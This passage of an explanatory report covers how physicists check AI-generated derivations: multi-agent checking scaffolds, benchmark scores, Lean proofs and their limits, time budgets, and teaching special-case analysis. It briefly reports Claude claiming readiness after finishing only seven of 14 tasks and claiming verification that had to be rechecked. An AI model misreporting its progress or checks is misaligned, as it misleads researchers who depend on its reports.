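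With this example, Claude solved the full problem using the example's method, whereas before it had introduced an extra field. It also solved one problem that it had failed with every other set. The improvement can't be attributed to the special case alone, because Hell and Thiele added advice on other steps and defined "flat background" at the same time.

But the change also left all three examples without a separate scalar field, and in two problems Claude failed to let that field vary. A model may copy an example's omissions as well as its contents, so a good example should include every ingredient of the full problem.

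A solved case included in the prompt can't also serve as an independent check, so a physicist who has two solved cases should leave one out of the prompt and use it for testing.

People may also have to ask for the limits. *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026) describes a project in which automated verification guided the model. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks two colleagues for pressing them to explore the asymptotic limits more clearly.

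### Teams of agents

Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) automates more of the process, including the choice of checks. It divides a problem among nine agents, each a copy of the same model with different instructions. A planner lists the checks the answer must pass, such as units, symmetries, limiting cases and conservation laws. A coding agent must test at least one limiting case and, if its result is a formula, compute it a second way.

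Three of the agents only check the work. A reviewer marks each result as verified, refuted or inconclusive. From time to time a senior critic looks for contradictions between results and for weaknesses in the overall plan. If the critic challenges a result that the reviewer has accepted, an adjudicator decides whether to keep it.

#### A wrong answer that passes two checks

Hugging Face illustrates the system with a problem about detecting errors in a quantum computer. Four quantum bits store the information of two, and a built-in test catches some of the errors that noise causes. The task is to find the fidelity F(p), the probability that the stored state is correct given that it passed the test, when each operation goes wrong with probability p. Three facts about the answer are easy to state:

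- Without noise the state is always correct, so F(0) = 1.
- The built-in test catches every single error, so for small p the fidelity falls in proportion to p², with no term in p.
- With very strong noise the result is nearly random among four possible states, so F(1) is about 1/4.

Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved the problem in 2 of 40 attempts. Most of the other attempts gave F(p) = 1, which would mean that noise never matters. That answer passes the first two checks but fails the third. Another wrong answer gave a probability of 25 at p = 0, so the first check is enough to reject it.

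With physics-intern, the same model succeeded in all 20 runs. Another method, which repeatedly combined several attempts, succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. When most of the early attempts wrongly gave F = 1, later rounds recombined that mistake, so the extra attempts by one model did not serve as independent checks.

In one run the critic rejected a correct formula because it calculated F(15/16) as about 6.78. The adjudicator recalculated the value and got about 0.25. The critic had still chosen an excellent special case. Each noisy operation has 16 possible outcomes, no error or one of 15 errors. At p = 15/16 all 16 are equally likely, so the result is completely random and F must be exactly 1/4, as the correct formula gives. A model can choose a good check and still get the arithmetic wrong, which is a reason to leave the arithmetic to software.

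#### Scores on the full benchmark

The example is easier than most of CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics problems with private solutions. Hugging Face reports these scores:

| Model | Alone | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model working alone on the May 2026 leaderboard, scored 30.6 per cent. The difference between that and 31.4 per cent is less than one problem out of 70. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a better guide to what the scaffold adds than to what current models can do.

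It is unclear how much of the gain came from checking. When Hugging Face ran Kimi K2.6 alone on its own computers, the model reached its output limit before answering 56 of the 70 problems. Dividing the work into smaller calls avoided that limit with or without checking. Early tests also suggested that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 benefit less from the scaffold than the Gemini models.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the checking agents produced about 37 per cent of the system's output, slightly more than the agents doing the calculations. The critic raised 234 objections, about 15 per cent of them against a result that the reviewer had already accepted. The adjudicator upheld 60 per cent of those challenges. A second round of checking can therefore change the outcome, but the adjudicator was a copy of the same model, so we can't tell from its rulings how often the critic was right.

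Even with the scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than two thirds of the problems. A physicist who receives an answer marked "verified" by such a system still has to test it. The record of the run lists the sanity checks the agents used, which can help the physicist choose a different one.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee about the steps. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language that a program such as Lean can read, and the program checks every inference. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions. The check catches errors in terms that vanish in every convenient special case, and in long stretches of algebra that a human reader might skim.

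Formalisation can reveal errors in published physics. Hugging Face mentions a 2026 project in which Joseph Tooby-Smith used Lean to study the stability of the two-Higgs-doublet model, a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one. A theory is stable if its energy can't fall without limit. While formalising a result about this condition, Tooby-Smith found an error in the original literature.

But Lean can't check whether the theorem describes the right physics. Like SymPy, it would confirm that the wrong speed formula follows from dv/dt = g + kv, even though the air resistance term has the wrong sign. The physicist still has to compare the assumptions with the real problem, and a good way to do that is to check special cases such as the ball's long-time limit.

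Formal definitions can also behave unexpectedly at special values. In Lean's main mathematical library, any number divided by zero equals zero. With that rule, the correct formula v = (g/k)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ) gives v = 0 at k = 0, so Lean would accept a proof that a ball in a vacuum never moves. The formal check therefore has to use the limit as k approaches zero, which correctly gives v = gt, instead of the value at k = 0.

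A theorem can even be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, real half-collinear momenta whose λ̃s point in different directions, as in the gluon calculation, don't exist in ordinary spacetime. If a formal statement assumed such momenta in ordinary spacetime, Lean would accept a proof of any formula for the amplitude, because there could be no counterexample. Proving that at least one set of momenta satisfies the assumptions rules this out.

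Much of theoretical physics also lacks the formal definitions that such proofs need. *Physics Supernova* (2025), which describes an AI system for physics olympiad problems, notes that no reliable automatic check exists for deriving formulas from a problem stated in words. *PhysProver* (2026), which describes a theorem prover for physics, used Lean to verify proofs, but a team member with physics expertise still checked that the model's outputs made physical sense.

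In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A critical blog post, *AI and Chiral Fermions*, appears to discuss this release. It repeats claims from X that some of the proofs are wrong and raises the question of whether readers can trust the Lean verification.

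If a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a reader can run the file and have Lean list the axioms the proof relies on. The list shows whether the author filled any gaps with the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. The reader then has to compare the formal theorem, including every definition it uses, with the claim in the manuscript.

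## Why checking has become most of the human work

In the gluon, graviton and C-parameter projects, people spent much longer working on the models' drafts than the models had spent producing them. Alex Lupsasca, who co-wrote the graviton paper and works for OpenAI, gives the broadest account of this, reporting in the company's post *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) that "verification and exposition" took the dominant share of the effort.

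### What the time figures cover

The gluon and graviton papers came out at most about a month apart, and Lupsasca says that much of that time went on confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up. He gives no hours and doesn't separate the time spent checking from the time spent writing. The two tasks overlap in practice, because an author who rewrites a derivation for publication has to follow each step. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied a preliminary draft of the paper, but an exponent in it was wrong, so editing the text was also a way of checking it.

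According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, OpenAI's internal model ran for 12 hours to prove the formula in the gluon paper. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

| Project | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | 12 hours | The internal model's running time for the proof |
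| Gluon formula | a week | The physicists' work afterwards, including writing |
| Graviton formula | 19 minutes | GPT-5.2 Pro's thinking time before its first formula, which was wrong |
| Graviton formula | "dominant share" | Checking and writing up, with no hours given |
| C-parameter | 2.5 hours | Claude's first pass through the analytic tasks, without simulations |
| C-parameter | 3 days | Everything up to a 20-page draft, including simulations |
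| C-parameter | about a week | Getting the results right |
| C-parameter | 2 weeks | The whole project |
| C-parameter without AI | 3 to 5 months | Schwartz's estimate for himself |
| C-parameter without AI | 1 to 2 years | Schwartz's estimate for himself and a second-year graduate student |

Schwartz's figures are the clearest support for the claim. He had a full draft on day three of a two-week project, so almost 80 per cent of the time came after the model had apparently finished. He spent some of that time on work other than checking, such as improving Claude's prose and telling it where to put the labels on its plots. But he had also done some checking during the first pass, when he noticed that Claude had said it was ready for the next stage after completing only seven of the 14 tasks in the current one.

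The gluon figures are harder to compare, because 12 hours of computing takes up almost none of a physicist's time. The week also excludes earlier work. Guevara had already derived a very complicated expression for the amplitudes, and the group had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT on it in spring 2025 without success. With that work included, checking may not have been the largest part of the project.

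None of the three accounts includes a breakdown of how the same physicists spent their time before they used AI, so the figures are evidence of where the time went in these projects, but not of how much the balance has changed.

### Cheaper drafts

Checking can take a larger share of the time even if it takes no longer than before. If drafting takes D weeks and checking takes C weeks, the share that goes on checking is

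C/(C + D).

Suppose a calculation used to take ten weeks to draft and two to check, so checking was 17 per cent of the work. If a model cuts the drafting to half a week and the checking still takes two weeks, checking becomes 80 per cent of the work, although the total has fallen from 12 weeks to two and a half. Even if drafting took no time, the two weeks of checking would remain, so the project could be at most six times faster.

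These numbers are only illustrative, but drafting really has become cheaper. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that Chandra and colleagues expected to take a world expert up to a day, at a cost of under three dollars each. Schwartz says he would also have had to check everything in a first project with a new graduate student, but no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

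A physicist can also use the time saved to start more calculations, each of which needs checking. Schwartz now typically runs four or five projects at once and moves between windows, checking the output and sending the next prompt. He still doesn't publish a paper every two weeks, because he now tries more ambitious problems and most of his attempts fail.

### Responsibility for the result

Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author. He says that arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before journal publication, forbids this because a language model can't take responsibility. He accepted the argument and wrote in the acknowledgements that Claude had done all the calculations, and that he had validated them and was fully responsible for the paper's content. The graviton paper doesn't list a model as an author either, but Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, signed it on the company's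 behalf.

The checking takes so long partly because, when Claude said it had verified a result, Schwartz still had to find out whether it had checked anything. Professors have always been responsible for their students' calculations too, and Schwartz notes that students often have their names on papers they don't fully understand. But a student whose name is on the paper has a strong reason to look for errors before the professor does.

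### Finding the right check

Schwartz says a student who didn't know how to do one of the standard cross-checks might need two weeks for it, while Claude took about five minutes. But Schwartz still had to name each check, and confirming the source of the main error took him hours.

Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, explain why choosing a check is difficult. Checking units follows a nearly fixed procedure, but a limiting case requires someone to decide which quantity to vary and where to send it. Their example is the acceleration of an object sliding down a slope at an angle α to the horizontal, with a coefficient of friction μ:

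a = g(sin α − μ cos α).

You would need a measurement to check the formula's acceleration at α = 27°, but you can check it at 90° by reasoning. The slope is then vertical, so nothing presses the object against it. There is no friction, and the acceleration must equal g, which is what the formula gives.

If the case is poorly chosen, passing the check can also mean very little. For example, as g goes to infinity, the final speed of an object falling through air goes to infinity too, which is correct but reveals hardly anything about the formula. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from the formula alone which case is informative, because choosing one requires knowledge of the physical situation.

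They also asked 31 physicists at one university, from doctoral candidates to professors, how difficult students find these checks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.51 for limiting cases and 0.30 for units, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). These ratings are opinions about students, and the survey did not test the physicists' own ability to check a formula.

Checking a derivation is also harder for someone who didn't write it. A physicist who derives a formula may remember hesitating over a sign or trying an approximation that failed, and can start checking there. A finished draft doesn't record those moments, so its reader has to treat every step as equally doubtful. Claude's notes on each task partly made up for this, but the project ran to more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), far too much to search for signs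 of doubt.

A fresh reader can catch slips that authors miss, because authors who reread their own work often see what they meant to write. A fresh reader is less useful against an error like Claude's jet factor, which looked natural even to an expert.

### Teaching people to check

Being able to calculate is different from being able to judge the result. Hofmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told primary-school children that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Most children combined the two numbers to get an answer.

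University students can leave out checks too. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don’t do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed 11 students of introductory physics. Six were taking a course whose homework instructions specifically suggested checking special cases, and five were taking a course without such prompts. None of the 11 checked a special case during the interviews or was familiar with the strategy. *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis*, an abstract about the same interviews, reports that one of the problems was written to encourage special-case checks.

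Eleven interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but a suggestion in the homework instructions clearly wasn't enough for those six students. Direct teaching seems to work better. Warren's *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (2005) describes activities that teach students how, when and why to check their answers, and a 2004/5 study that tested the activities by comparing students in two large introductory courses.

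Hofmann and colleagues cite several studies, including later work by Warren (2010), in which explicit teaching led students to use such checks more, although the gains varied by check. Students' understanding of unit checks and special cases improved greatly, and they became better at solving problems.

*Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (Kuo, 2019) compares three parallel sections of an introductory course. In two sections, one with an experienced instructor and one with a novice, students learned to connect their calculations with physical concepts. The third followed a traditional course. On three test questions, students from the first two sections combined calculations and concepts more often and gave more correct solutions. Students were not randomly assigned to sections, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

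Students also need practice doing the checks. Gire describes a course at Oregon State University in which students get less guidance over time. The class first lists ways to make sense of an answer, and students must use at least three of them in later homework. Eventually the instructions mention only that students should make sense of their answers. Students knew many of the strategies when they arrived but often needed support in using them.

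Even a student who picks a good case can misuse it. In *Student Application of Special-Case Analysis for Physics Sense-Making*, Hahn, Emigh and colleagues found that some of the reasoning in students' homework was comparable to an expert's. But some students justified the result of a special case by citing their "correct mathematics", which is circular because the special case is meant to test the mathematics. Claude's consistency check on the soft factor had a similar fault.

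All of these studies tested students, mostly beginners, on course problems. They don't measure how often a professional physicist misses an error in a 20-page draft, or how long it takes to find one. An experienced physicist has already used special cases for years.

The studies may apply more directly to someone checking a draft outside their own field. That person knows what a limiting case is but, like a student, may not know which limits have reliable answers. A list of the field's standard checks and their expected results would probably help them more than a general instruction to check carefully, just as named checks worked better with Claude.

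In the survey by Hofmann and colleagues, physicists agreed that their own courses could make more use of these strategies (0.66 on the same scale) and saw little fundamental difficulty in adding them (0.16).

### The load on referees and readers

When authors check too little, other people end up doing the checking. Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics went through several models and a journal's review before Oppenheim and Diósi each wrote a paper explaining what was wrong with its argument. Five outside physicists checked OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem and gave their verdict 15 days after the announcement.

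A committee can't do that for every result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. A referee who checked one every working day, which is optimistic for research mathematics, would need about three years to finish. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which should reduce the work but won't eliminate it.

Software companies have met the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company where the number of code changes per developer rose 2.09-fold and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

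That last result may be less reassuring for physicists. A company runs its code every day and can reverse a faulty change, but a wrong formula may stay in the literature until someone uses it in a case where the error matters.

### Evidence on the other side

Checking can dominate the human work even when AI reduces the total, as it seems to have done in Schwartz's project. He estimated that the project would have taken three to five months without AI, or about 13 to 22 weeks. It took two weeks, which is roughly 6.5 to 11 times faster (he describes it as tenfold). He would have saved months even if he had spent the entire two weeks checking. But the estimate is his own, and nobody did the same calculation without AI for comparison.

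Models also do part of the checking. In the earlier example, suppose that carrying out the tests takes one of the two weeks of checking, and that a model can do it in minutes. That leaves one week of checking and half a week of drafting, so checking takes half as long as before but is still two thirds of the work.

Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*. They argue that software can now catch errors that would once have taken people months to find. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who ran an argument from one of his papers through Lean and found that a step that had seemed clear was not rigorously justified. But they add that translating an informal argument into a form a computer can process often takes substantial effort, which uses up some of the time saved on checking. One author works at Google DeepMind, and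 the article declares competing interests.

The main accounts of the physics projects come from sources with ties to the AI companies or the researchers. Lupsasca works for OpenAI, the Gazette is Harvard's own news outlet and relied on interviews with two of the gluon paper's authors, and Anthropic published Schwartz's account. Saying that most of the effort went into checking can also be a way of praising a model, because it implies that the model did the original work quickly. Time records from physicists without such ties would be better evidence.

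Derivations from more recent models still need checking. The 2026 spin-glass paper used several of these models, and its author verified every step. This is evidence that careful physicists still check everything, but it doesn't show that checking takes most of their time.

Other physicists see the main human contribution as taste, creativity or asking good questions. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Schwartz and three other speakers largely agreed on this at a session in March 2026. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, called asking questions "the essence of being a good physicist". He and Schwartz thought that AI might learn to do this within a decade.

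The two views are compatible, because the most valuable part of a project may take less time than the rest. Strominger chose the gluon problem carefully. Earlier attempts to solve it had failed, but physicists understood it well enough to state it clearly to a model. The figures in the table don't include the time he spent choosing the problem.

Choosing what to check also takes judgement. Burtsev and colleagues report that most AI-generated conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still decide which ones to pursue. Testing a quick special case can rule out many of the false ones, but someone who knows the field has to decide whether any of the rest are worth a week of checking.
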